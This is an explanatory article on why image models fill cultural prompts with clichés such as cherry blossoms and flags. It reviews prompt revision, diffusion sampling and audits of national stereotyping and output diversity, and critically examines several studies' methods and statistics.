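# Why image models answer cultural prompts with clichés such as cherry blossoms and flags, and what this does to creative work

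## How a short prompt becomes an image, and what counts as a cliché

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. People use them to make posters, illustrations, advertisements and book covers, often from a prompt of a dozen words or fewer. When the prompt names a country or a culture, the picture tends to contain that country's best-known symbols. Language models tend to do something similar when they write stories or name characters. Critics complain of clichés, stereotypes, sameness and a lack of originality, but a picture can have one of these faults without the others.

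The obvious answers to the request "a poster for a festival of Japanese culture" are cherry blossom, Mount Fuji, a torii (the gate at the entrance to a Shinto shrine) and the red disc of the national flag. Each is a cliché, meaning a motif so strongly tied to a theme that most people would name it first. A designer would probably think of the same four, but after discarding them might arrive at the paper paddle children use to scoop goldfish at summer fairs, the plastic model dishes in a restaurant window, the numbered wooden shoe lockers of a public bath, or a layout divided into compartments like a lunch box.

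The clichés do have a use. A torii gate is a typical motif because it is common in pictures of Japan, and a diagnostic one because it is rare elsewhere and so identifies the theme at once. A commuter train is a bigger part of daily life for many people in Japan, but a train on a poster could be almost anywhere. The gate lets passers-by grasp what the festival is about in the couple of seconds they have.

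### From request to picture

A commercial system rarely passes the user's words straight to the image model. A language model first rewrites them into a longer description, a step called prompt revision. The Microsoft Lens Team (2026) calls this standard practice in *Lens*, an unusually full account of how one image model works. In an example from OpenAI's current documentation, the revised prompt for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf makes the animals "cute and friendly" and the style "warm, heartwarming". When a prompt names a place, the rewriter can add landmarks. In Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a help page for the now retired DALL-E 3, the revised version of "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" includes the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. A rewriter that treated the festival request the same way would add Mount Fuji.

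Users may never learn that their prompt was rewritten. Companies typically show the revised text to programmers but not on their websites, according to *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026). Programmers using Google's Imagen models can switch the rewriter off, though this may reduce image quality, and the service returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. Some newer systems do more than rewrite the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can reason and search the web while turning a basic prompt into a finished image.

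Next, a text encoder turns the revised prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Lens uses a language model for this. Its makers trained the image model only on English captions and found that it could still follow prompts in other languages, including Japanese. Even when someone types the festival request in Japanese, the image model therefore relies on what it learned from English captions.

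The picture starts as random noise, like the static on an untuned television. A diffusion model has learned to remove noise from images, and it removes a little at each step (20 steps, in Lens) until a clean picture remains. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, so changing the seed gives a different picture for the same prompt. A sampling technique called guidance makes the picture match the prompt more closely but usually reduces variety.

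Some features of an image settle earlier than others. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to read an image model's internal signals partway through generation and answer questions about the finished picture. By step 6 of 28, it could answer many questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint, but its answers about textures, clothing and colours improved a good deal at later steps. On the festival poster, the position of a mountain probably settles before the colour of its slopes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an autoregressive model, which builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, with each piece depending on those before it.

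What the model draws depends on its training. Lens was trained on 800 million images. GPT-4.1, a language model that can also read images, wrote their captions, which average about 109 words, and an automatic filter removed pictures with low scores for beauty. Such training teaches a model how people depict things, which may differ from how things are. Goree's *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?* gives the example of an armadillo that the image generator Midjourney placed in a landscape resembling southern Utah. Armadillos don't live in Utah, but artists often put them in deserts.

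Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains the image model further to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. For Lens, GPT-4.1-mini did the rating, scoring images for about 8,400 prompts against checklists of mostly prompt-specific items. It scored each image separately, so an image did not score higher for differing from others made for the same prompt.

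Outsiders cannot trace the festival request this closely through every product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists only broad categories of training data sources, such as public internet material and data from partners, and does not describe how the model generates an image.

### What the request leaves open

A prompt is underspecified when it leaves most visible features of the image open. The festival request specifies only a poster advertising a festival of Japanese culture. It leaves open the century, the region, the season, the colours, the lettering, the viewpoint, whether there are people, and whether the image is a photograph or a woodcut. Even ten open features with five sensible options each would allow almost ten million different posters.

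A longer prompt helps only up to a point. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, observe that a prompt specifying every object, shadow and texture might need about as much detail as the pixels themselves. Their example is a family having breakfast. The user has not mentioned the food or the wood of the table, and which of the two matters depends on the user's purpose, which is also unstated. For a furniture catalogue, it is the table. An assistant can ask about some of these details but not all of them, and every part of the picture needs some colour, so it still has to guess a good deal.

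Developers treat this guessing as part of the model's task. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reproduces instructions for checking a model that expands short prompts. These instructions describe imagination as "wanted", provided that the model gives a reason for each specific detail it adds. The paper does not discuss clichés, but this rule might favour them, since it is much easier to give a reason for putting cherry blossom on a Japanese poster than for putting shoe lockers there.

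None of this explains why a system would fill in the same details every time. A default is a feature or motif that a model repeatedly supplies when the prompt leaves it open. A system could in principle draw on many options instead, and OpenAI has roughly that aim for people in images. It says the model should reflect "a relevant range of possibilities" and not only the most common demographics.

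### Four complaints about the result

Someone who dislikes the finished poster may object that it is stereotyped, that it is inaccurate, that all the versions look alike, or that none of them is original. Each of these can be true without the others.

A stereotype is a fixed, simplified picture of a group or place, and even an original image can contain one. Suppose one poster in a varied batch differs from the others by showing a tea gathering from inside the kettle, a view no poster has used before. Its details are accurate, down to the correctly tied sashes, but every woman is kneeling to serve a man, so the poster still presents Japanese women as servants. An image can also be a cliché without demeaning anyone, as with cherry blossoms.

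There is some evidence that image models can stereotype even when they make few errors. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, gave four image models short descriptions of scenes that omitted details such as a person's gender or race. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images, the highest rate of the four, but it also had the highest average stereotype score, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. The differences in stereotype score were small (the lowest was 3.16), and matching a prompt is a weaker test than depicting a culture accurately.

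An image can be inaccurate without being a cliché. A poster might show a runner in a festival crowd, unlike anything else in its batch, but with the right side of his cotton robe closed over the left, which is how people in Japan dress the dead. A participant in *Imagining the Far East* (2025), a study of how East Asian women see AI-generated images of East Asian women, met a comparable mistake when she asked for a woman from northern China and got the scenery of the southern provinces. A cliché can also be accurate. *KnowVis* (2026), a test of world knowledge in image models, includes a request for a torii gate and accepts either of two traditional forms, one with upward-curving ends to the top crossbar and one with a straight top. A gate that passes this test can still be a cliché, because it is the first thing most people would think of.

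Sameness is visible only across several images. One prompt run with twenty seeds might give twenty posters of the shoe lockers in a public bath, all seen from the same corner of the room. Each poster would be accurate, inoffensive and surprising on its own, but a client who had asked for different options would not have them. This is usually called mode collapse, which means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few likely answers when many are acceptable. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of a wedding cake that may always come out tall, tiered and white although the prompt mentions neither shape nor colour.

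The twenty posters could instead show Mount Fuji, a torii gate, a crane, a paper lantern, a folding fan, a carp, a great wave and so on, each drawn correctly and in a different style. They would be unoriginal, because the public already expects every one of these motifs, but they would not be false, demeaning or alike.

The shoe lockers and the twenty familiar symbols show why diversity should be kept separate from novelty. Diversity is how much a set of outputs for one prompt differ from each other, and a researcher can measure it from the outputs alone. Novelty is how much an output differs from what already exists or what people expect, so measuring it requires a comparison, such as a collection of earlier posters or a survey of what people would predict. A method that doubles the diversity of a batch may only have added a wider range of clichés.

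### What each kind of study can show

In an audit, researchers send a system a planned list of prompts and count what appears in the results. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025), for instance, examines whether image models give some countries political symbols, above all flags, and others symbols of heritage. Audits can establish how often a motif appears in a particular version of a product but, as Urman and colleagues object, not which stage put it there, because they cover only the final image. Their percentages also depend on the choice of prompts. Dai and colleagues found the stereotype in 52% of the images that one model, Qwen-Image, made from prompts that left the relevant attribute open. But they kept only 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes, the ones where that model already leaned towards the stereotype, so the figure is not a rate for prompts in general.

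Repeated sampling, or sending the same prompt many times, directly measures how diverse a model's images are, but not how novel they are. OpenAI sent prompts such as "a doctor" 20 times each. With the GPT-4o image model, 46% of the prompts for a single person produced more than one gender across the 20 images, compared with 35% for DALL·E 3.

To find a cause, researchers need a controlled experiment, in which they change one thing and hold the rest constant. Urman and colleagues fed original and revised prompts to the same two image models with the same settings, so they could attribute the extra national symbols in the images from revised prompts to the revision. But their main experiment covers only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and their wider audit of 31 combinations of language and place does not include Japan.

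Theorists start from a simplified description of training or sampling and work out what must follow. This can explain why a tendency should arise and when it should disappear, but only measurement can show whether a real system fits the description.

Pranav M R and colleagues ran 456 sessions in which 76 participants described a reference picture to an assistant so that the system could reproduce it. Participants came closer to the picture and answered fewer questions when the assistant had been trained to ask more useful ones. This is good evidence about conveying an image that already exists. The festival's organisers have no reference picture, and an assistant that is better at recovering what users have in mind may still produce cherry blossom if that is what the organisers already imagine.

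## Audits of images made from prompts that name a country

Changing only the country in a prompt can show what the country's name adds to a picture. Zhilong Zhao and Yindi Liu did this for *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, with prompts such as "women in China". They combined 12 countries with 11 concepts, including the country itself, men, women, students, cities, cuisine and festivals. In September and October 2025, they ran each of the 132 prompts once on each of three models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and NanoBanana (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image), and got 396 images.

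Four vision-language models (language models that can also process images) then counted the political symbols, such as flags and parliament buildings, and the cultural symbols, such as traditional clothing, temples and lanterns, in every picture. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B. They also rated how modern the scene looked, from 1 to 5, and how prominent any national flag was, from 0 (no flag) to 4 (the flag dominates the image). Each average below covers 33 images.

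| Country | Flag prominence (0–4) | Cultural symbols per image |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.13 | 1.92 |
| United Kingdom | 1.83 | 3.17 |
| Australia | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Brazil | 0.60 | 3.08 |
| Russia | 0.33 | 3.89 |
| France | 0.32 | 3.73 |
| Germany | 0.20 | 3.55 |
| South Korea | 0.16 | 3.43 |
| India | 0.04 | 4.34 |
| China | 0.02 | 4.21 |
| Japan | 0.02 | 4.54 |
| Egypt | 0.00 | 4.67 |

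Japan's flag scores add up to less than one point across all 33 images. The models almost never included the red disc when the prompt didn't ask for it, though it may be one of the first things people think of for a Japanese poster. They used cultural symbols instead, and used more of them for Japan than for any other country except Egypt.

The difference between Western and non-Western countries depended heavily on the subject of the prompt and was largest for festivals. Images of non-Western festivals had an average of 6.80 cultural symbols, against 4.38 for Western ones, and 0.18 political symbols, against 3.13. Images of cities hardly differed. Images of women in non-Western countries had more cultural symbols (3.90) than images of men there (2.52), while in Western countries the two were about equal.

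### How far to trust the flag study

Zhao and Liu averaged the scores for each country, so their comparisons between countries use 12 data points. The five Western countries had more prominent flags than the other seven (p = 0.031), but the difference in political symbols could be due to chance (p = 0.065). After seeing that the United States and the United Kingdom scored clearly higher than the other ten countries, Zhao and Liu compared the two groups and got p-values below 0.001. Choosing the pair this way almost guaranteed a tiny p-value. They call this analysis exploratory, but the paper's main thesis, that image models now centre on the English-speaking world, depends on it. Australia's flag score of 0.67 also doesn't fit that thesis well.

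Their composite indices are weaker evidence than the flag scores. One index measures political sovereignty and the other "cultural exoticization":

$$PSI = 0.4\,\frac{F}{4} + 0.3\,S + 0.3\,\frac{P}{P_{max}}$$

$$CEI = 0.4\,\frac{C}{C_{max}} + 0.3\left(1-\frac{M}{5}\right) + 0.3\left(1-\frac{F}{4}\right)$$

Here F is flag prominence, S is 1 if the image contains any sign of state power and 0 otherwise, P and C are the counts of political and cultural symbols, and M is modernity. The final score is PSI minus CEI, on a scale from −1 to +1. A flag raises PSI and lowers CEI, and it also counts as a political symbol and as a sign of state power. Adding one dominant flag to an image that had no political symbols therefore raises its score by at least a full point. A picture of an entirely modern office with no flag and no cultural symbols scores −0.3, which is supposed to indicate exoticization.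 Australia's average, which Zhao and Liu class as moderate exoticization, is −0.241, slightly higher than the office's score.

The coding rules add some bias. Big Ben counts as a political symbol and the Eiffel Tower as a cultural one, so images of these landmarks make Britain look political and France look cultural. The instructions to the coding models give the US Capitol and the American flag as examples of political symbols, and Chinese lanterns, Indian bindis and Japanese kimonos as examples of cultural ones. These examples could bias the coders towards the expected result. The coders also counted every instance separately, so three people in kimonos added three symbols to the count, and a crowded festival scores higher than a portrait with the same single motif.

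The festival result also contains an error. Twelve countries and three models give 36 festival images, 15 Western and 21 non-Western, so a t-test on them should have 34 degrees of freedom. Zhao and Liu report t(142), which implies 144 observations, and their supplement lists 60 Western and 84 non-Western images. Both figures are exactly four times the true number, so it seems each image was entered once for each of its four coders. Recalculating from the reported effect size with 36 images lowers the t-value for cultural symbols from 6.7 to about 3.3. That is still hard to attribute to chance, so the finding probably stands, but with a much wider margin of error.

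All three models showed the same pattern, Midjourney most strongly and GPT-Image-1 least. Zhao and Liu attribute the ranking to training data. They describe NanoBanana as open-source, but it is a closed Google product, so their explanation is guesswork.

None of this undermines the plain flag scores much, because flags are easy to see and the two human experts who checked 67 of the images agreed on them almost perfectly. But the scores have no baseline for how common flags are in each country. Americans may fly more flags than people in Japan do, in which case a model that draws more flags in its American images is accurate.

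### Comparing generated images with photographs

*Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) supplies such a baseline. Its test set, CULTIVate, covers 576 activities, including greetings, dances, weddings, meals and games, in 16 countries. Japan is not one of them. The prompts had the form "A photorealistic photo of [activity] in [country]". The six models tested were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image, DALL-E 3, GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The first three made ten images per prompt, and the others made one because of the cost.

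To measure exaggeration, the researchers first had a language model list things that an image model might overdo for a given country and activity. A program called VQAScore then rated how well each phrase on the list fitted the generated image, and how well it fitted a handful of real photographs of the same activity. The exaggeration score is

$$EXAG = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{d \in S}\ \max\bigl(0,\ f(I_n,d)-\bar f(d)\bigr)$$

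where S is the list, f(Iₙ, d) is how well phrase d fits the n-th generated image, and f̄(d) is the average fit for the photographs. Suppose "sombreros" gets 0.50 for a generated Mexican party and 0.45 for the photographs, while "Mexican flags everywhere" gets 0.40 and 0.20. The excesses are 0.05 and 0.20. Only the larger one counts, so the image scores 0.20.

This score measures only excess over the photographs, so it misses clichés, such as sombreros, that are as common in the photographs as in the generated images. The photographs came from Google searches in English and the local language, and the researchers kept the five out of 20 that best matched the prompt according to CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture fits a text. Their results suggest that scores of this kind favour exaggerated pictures. The photographs may therefore be somewhat stereotyped, which would make the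 generated images look less stereotyped than they are. But because the score takes the largest excess from a long list, nearly any image, even another real photograph, will score above zero. The comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the absolute values.

| Model | Exaggeration, Global North | Exaggeration, Global South | Faithfulness, Global North | Faithfulness, Global South |
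|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The Global North here means the United States, Spain, Italy, Germany and France, and the Global South means the other 11 countries. Every model exaggerated more for the South, but only by 0.01 to 0.04, and the reported spread within each group is often about as large. The faithfulness score combines how many of the expected elements appear, how few wrong ones appear, and how little the image exaggerates. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored best on faithfulness (level with GPT-Image-1 for the North), but it and DALL-E 3 scored worst on exaggeration. It included more of the right details but also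 exaggerated some of them, so better cultural knowledge does not seem to prevent clichés.

The exaggeration score correlated only weakly with ratings by people from the countries concerned, at 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering. But two people from the same country agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.34, so there may be little room for any score to do better.

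### Why the two studies seem to disagree about flags

Malakouti and colleagues also list the three things that the models exaggerated most for each country. For celebrations, the lists include national flags for nine of the 16 countries: Brazil, Italy, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United States. Flags are also on the lists for meals in Brazil, the Philippines, South Africa and Turkey. The lists for other countries include red lanterns for China, the Eiffel Tower and baguettes for France, and cuckoo clocks and Alpine hats for Germany.

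These findings mostly agree with Zhao and Liu's for the six countries that both studies cover. Flags are on the exaggeration lists for the United States and Brazil, which had the highest flag scores of the six in Zhao and Liu's data, and are absent from the lists for France, Germany, India and China, which had the lowest. Zhao and Liu found prominent flags only for the United States and the United Kingdom, but their sample did not include Mexico, Turkey or Spain, where the claim of oversized flags is most surprising.

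The prompts probably explain part of the remaining difference. People often put out flags at celebrations, and Zhao and Liu mixed festivals with ten other concepts, such as cuisine and the elderly. The measures also differ. A flag that is small but slightly more common than in photographs raises the exaggeration score but barely raises the score on Zhao and Liu's scale.

The lists also partly reflect the instruction used to generate them, which gave the language model "giant flags" as an example of a likely exaggeration. That exact phrase appears in the lists for Nigeria and the Philippines. Since the score considers only listed phrases, a motif that the language model left out could not rank first. The lists are decent evidence that flags are overdone in images of some of these countries, but they don't reliably show that flags are what the image models overdo most.

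### Scores that reward the obvious

Developers and researchers often judge image models by automatic scores for how well a picture matches its prompt. Malakouti and colleagues compared several of these scores with ratings by people from 11 countries of how well an image showed an activity in their own country. The scores correlated weakly, if at all, with the ratings. PickScore had the highest correlation, at 0.15, while VQAScore had 0.14 and ImageReward had −0.08. The ratings of two people from the same country had a correlation of 0.58.

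One example is "elephant, ant, man", an Indonesian version of rock-paper-scissors that people play with their hands. A picture containing actual elephants got a higher CLIPScore than a more faithful one, because elephants match the words. In general, the scores rose as images became more exaggerated, while people's ratings of faithfulness fell. A developer who used such a score to choose between two versions of a model might therefore pick the one that produces more clichés.

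Some automatic judges do better. GPT-4o reached 0.48 when the researchers simply asked it how faithful an image was, and their own much more elaborate method reached 0.47. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a model trained to replace the older scores. It aims for what is culturally plausible given the prompt, which should help with the elephants but not necessarily with clichés, because cherry blossom on a Japanese poster is plausible.

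### What people from the country object to

Researchers have to ask people whether they mind the symbols in these images, because counting the symbols can't show this. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) had people from eight countries (Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda) judge images of their own country. The images came from Google's Gemini app, using 13 prompts such as "Generate an image of a birthday party in Ireland", with three images per prompt for each country, or 312 in total. Evaluators answered yes or no to whether each image was stereotypical and whether it was demeaning.

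The evaluators judged nearly 75% of the images stereotypical, and half of those demeaning. The difference between the two judgements was clearest in Switzerland and Uganda. The Swiss evaluators found every image stereotypical and none demeaning. They explained that the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. The Ugandan evaluators found 60% of their images demeaning. The app drew poor, rural scenes even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala, and one evaluator remarked that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025". Another worried that such pictures would keep tourists away.

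Birthday parties had the worst clichés. The Irish ones had leprechaun hats, shamrocks, Irish flags and a great deal of green and gold. One evaluator said, "I think it interpreted it as having an Irish-themed birthday party." The prompt gave Ireland as the party's location, but the app used it as the theme. Everyday scenes in Mexico similarly had Day of the Dead decorations, which the Mexican evaluators blamed on the Pixar film *Coco*.

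The percentages are uncertain. About three people judged the images for each country, one of them usually a member of the research team. The Pakistani group agreed with each other fairly well, but the South Korean and Nigerian groups agreed no more than they would by chance. The Nigerian group called only 3% of its images demeaning, but its one woman, the only member still living in Nigeria, objected to a portrait that the two men were happy with. Kiden and colleagues also noticed that Gemini returned very similar images when they sent similar prompts within a short time, and they suspect that the app was reusing earlier work. If so, the 312 images are not all independent, and some of their similarity comes from the app rather than the model.

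*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a much lower figure. Three raters judged each of its 3,637 images, which covered ten countries, this time including Japan. The images came from FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Imagen 3 and GPT-Image. Depending on the model, raters flagged between 10% and 16% of the images as stereotypical.

The prompts may account for much of the gap between 16% and 75%. Kiden and colleagues asked for "a person" or "a birthday party" in a country and let the app choose the other details. The prompts in CulturalFrames describe a particular scene, such as an elderly Iranian man praying in a quiet mosque, so the models had fewer details to fill in with defaults. The raters also saw only one image per prompt and model, and a motif is harder to recognise as a stereotype in one picture than in three in a row. No one has tested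 these explanations directly.

Across all four models, images of Japan and Iran were flagged as stereotypical most often. Raters from these two countries also complained mostly about missing details that the prompt had not mentioned but anyone from the country would expect, such as a ritual, the right clothes or a recognisable local setting. These results may partly reflect who did the rating. The Japanese raters were the oldest group, with an average age of 44, and in Japan older raters gave lower marks than younger ones for how well images matched the prompt.

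Nayak and colleagues report that models missed cultural expectations 44% of the time, meaning that raters gave less than full marks in 44% of cases. In 68% of those cases, the image left out something the prompt explicitly asked for, and in 49% it left out something expected but unstated; some had both problems. The 44% figure is therefore only partly about culture, since many of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as showing filled buns when the prompt asked for dumplings.

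They also grouped Imagen 3's pictures by visual similarity. Those for Asian countries formed clear clusters, while those for other regions largely overlapped. Raters in Europe and South America had trouble finding anything specific to their country in the images. A model apparently produces a distinct look for Japan and a much less distinct one for Chile. Some of this could come from Imagen 3's prompt rewriter, which was switched on.

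Nayak and colleagues generated only one image per prompt with each model, so they checked whether a second try would have helped. They ran every prompt four times with FLUX.1-dev, and by a standard measure of variety, the four images were equivalent to about 1.5 distinct ones. They also looked at four images for each of 20 prompts where raters had found a cultural mistake, and for every prompt the mistake appeared in at least three of the four.

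### When the prompt names no country

In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave five open image models prompts for 36 subjects, such as a house, a chef or a dessert. They tested each subject without a country name and with the name of China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria or the United States. The models were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large.

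One audit sorted all the images from a model into clusters that looked alike, then compared how each country's images were spread over the clusters. A proximity score of 1 means that two sets of images were spread identically. The highest scores were 0.892 for the United States and images with no country named, 0.888 for China and South Korea, and 0.864 for Kenya and Nigeria. These scores are too close together to rank, but they show that images with no country named, such as a chef of no stated nationality, resembled the American images about as much as the Chinese images resembled the South Korean ones. Both the American images and those with no country named also leaned modern in all five models, while the results for the other countries were mostly mixed or too small to be significant.

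The United States was the only Western country in the sample, so the test cannot distinguish an American default from a generally Western one. Seo and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their first version that the models default to the "Global North". In the version published in July 2026, they changed this to "U.S. like", which is closer to what they measured.

This result is slightly at odds with the flag scores. If naming the United States barely changes a picture, the American images should not be full of flags. But clusters of similar-looking images are a coarse measure, so a flag on the wall behind a chef might not move the picture into a different cluster. The systems also differ. Seo and colleagues ran open models directly, while Zhao and Liu used commercial services, which may rewrite the prompt first. Urman and colleagues found that rewriting can add national motifs, such as kangaroos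 for Australia.

Seo and colleagues also asked two image-editing models to transform a picture into, for example, the Nigerian style while keeping the person and the pose. Qwen-Image-Edit often changed the colours or added emblems of the country but left the clothes, buildings and signs much as they were. Pictures restyled for other countries frequently turned into drawings or paintings, while those restyled for the United States stayed photographic. These observations come from looking at examples rather than from counts. They suggest that the models take a shortcut by using a few motifs that identify a country, because adding a flag is easier than creating a believable street.

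In a separate test with all the editing models, the researchers asked for the same change five times in a row, and people from the countries concerned gave the images lower and lower ratings. CLIPScore stayed level or rose slightly, so someone relying on it would not have noticed the decline.

### Newer models

None of these audits includes an image model released in 2026, and audits of newer models have mostly studied other topics. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) covers GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, but it examines social bias in pictures that tell a story, not national symbols. Its automatic evaluator, which answered multiple-choice questions about each image, agreed with human annotators only 67% to 73% of the time. This is a reason for caution if the flag study is repeated on newer models with an automatic evaluator. Spotting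 a flag is easier than judging what a scene implies, but many cultural motifs fall between the two in difficulty.

*When the Judge Acts* (2026) examines a step that none of the earlier audits isolated. Some systems can generate several candidate images and have a vision-language model judge which one the user receives. The study's instructions to the judge include the sentence "Do not assume that stereotypical visual markers imply greater cultural accuracy." A judge that assumed this anyway would give the user the most clichéd candidate, even when the image model had produced a better one.

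### Invented pictures of Japan

Outside the audits, AI images of Japan circulate widely on social media. *How AI Is Warping Everyone’s Perceptions of Japan*, an article in the online magazine Unseen Japan, collects several. One shows a river at dawn covered in cherry blossom. Another shows a nonexistent view of Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing from an escalator that seems to float in the sky. A third shows the Seikan Tunnel, a railway tunnel beneath the seabed in northern Japan, running through open water among coral reefs. The article argues that such images reduce the country to a cute, idealised version of itself, and that viewers often cannot tell they are invented.

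In 2024, Fukuoka Prefecture took down a new tourism website made with AI because it advertised attractions that did not exist, including a "Uminaka Happiness World".

These cases show that the pictures reach people, but they are weak evidence of how often a model would produce them unprompted. We don't know what the posters typed, how many images they threw away, or whether they asked for blossom. People who post for likes have good reason to keep the prettiest and most recognisable version, so the river of blossom may owe as much to their taste as to the model's defaults.

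## How few ideas a model offers when one prompt is repeated

Most of the audits above generated one image per prompt with each system. With one image, a researcher can spot a cliché but can't tell whether the next image would repeat it, which matters to a client who wants ten different festival posters. Researchers test this by repeated sampling, which means running the same prompt many times and counting the different answers.

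### Counting defaults

Any two images of a cookie differ in some pixels, so a count of ideas has to ignore trivial differences. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) counts features that a person would name, such as the cookie's shape. It covers 100 everyday concepts, including cookies, suitcases and teapots. For each concept, GPT-4o writes six prompts that leave these features unspecified. Three put the object in a familiar setting, such as Christmas festivities, and three in an odd one, such as a volcano crater. The image model makes 100 images for each prompt. GPT-4o also lists about four unspecified attributes of each concept and their possible values, then identifies the values in every image. In a check on 1,000 images, its answers matched the majority view of three human annotators 90% of the time.

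The score for one attribute is its normalised entropy:

$$\hat H = \frac{-\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)}{\log_2 k}$$

Here p(v) is the share of images with value v, and k is the number of possible values. The score is 0 if every image has the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. Suppose a cookie can be round, square, star-shaped or tree-shaped, and 100 images contain 98 round cookies, one square one and one star. The sum is 0.16, and dividing it by log₂ 4, which is 2, gives 0.08. Twenty-five cookies of each shape would score 1. Seventy round cookies and ten of each other shape would score 0.68, so one value can be far more common than the others even when the score is middling.

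Rassin and colleagues applied this to 720,000 images from 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives each model's average score, first for one prompt at a time and then for all six prompts pooled.

| Model | One prompt | Six prompts pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| DeepFloyd-M | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
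| DeepFloyd-L | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| SDXL | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| SDXL-LCM | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2B) | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The pooled diversity score falls from 0.64 for the early Stable Diffusion models to 0.47 for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. Rassin and colleagues say a model has a default when at least 80% of its images of a concept share the same value for an attribute, and they found defaults in 39% to 56% of the 405 combinations of concept and attribute, depending on the model. For "a princess at a children's party", FLUX.1-dev always drew a white princess in a dress and tiara, and scored 0.22.

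Larger models tended to score lower on variety, but the sample had only 12 models, which also differed in design and training data, so size may not be the cause. Models that more often failed to draw the requested object scored higher. Some of the older models' variety may therefore come from following prompts loosely.

A score of 1 isn't ideal either. Most bananas are yellow, so a model that drew yellow, green and brown bananas equally often would score higher but be less accurate. The score also doesn't measure novelty, so a model that divided its festival posters evenly between cherry blossom, Mount Fuji, torii gates and red discs would also score 1.

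### Comparison with the training images

Rassin and colleagues think much of the sameness comes from captions that leave out the obvious. People write "banana" rather than "yellow banana", so the pictures a model learns to connect with the bare word are nearly all yellow. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.4 and 2.1, which learned from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They gathered up to 150 captions per concept that mentioned the object but not the attribute in question, and scored the pictures paired with those captions. They then had each model draw 20 new images per caption.

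The LAION pictures scored 0.64 or 0.65, and the generated ones scored between 0.62 and 0.68. The proportions were also similar, since matching the two sets would mean changing the attribute in only 10% to 13% of the images, or 17% to 18% when the prompts were new rather than LAION captions.

This is good evidence that the three models reproduced the proportions in their training data. It doesn't explain the fall to 0.47, because these three are among the most varied of the 12 models and about as varied as their training images. Either the newer models' training images are more uniform, or something else in the way developers build them narrows the output. The role of the captions is also inferred, since the comparison did not include a model trained on fuller captions.

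### Newer and faster image models

The little evidence on newer models doesn't suggest that variety has recovered. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* that few-step models return nearly identical images for different seeds. Developers train these models to produce an image in one to four steps instead of dozens.

The Vendi Score was used to measure variety among four images generated from each prompt, on a scale from 1 (all identical) to 4 (all entirely different). FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, the newest of the three models tested, scored lowest at 1.73, which means its four images had less variety than two entirely different ones. SDXL-Turbo scored 1.94 and DMD2 scored 2.04.

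Shi and colleagues did not compare their models with slower ones, so their results don't establish that using fewer steps causes the sameness. In the GRADE results, SDXL-Turbo, a one-step version of SDXL, scored well below SDXL, but FLUX.1-schnell, which also needs only a few steps, did no worse than the slower FLUX.1-dev. No one seems to have published comparable figures for the large commercial image models of 2026, such as GPT Image 2.

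### What Midjourney draws when it doesn't recognise a word

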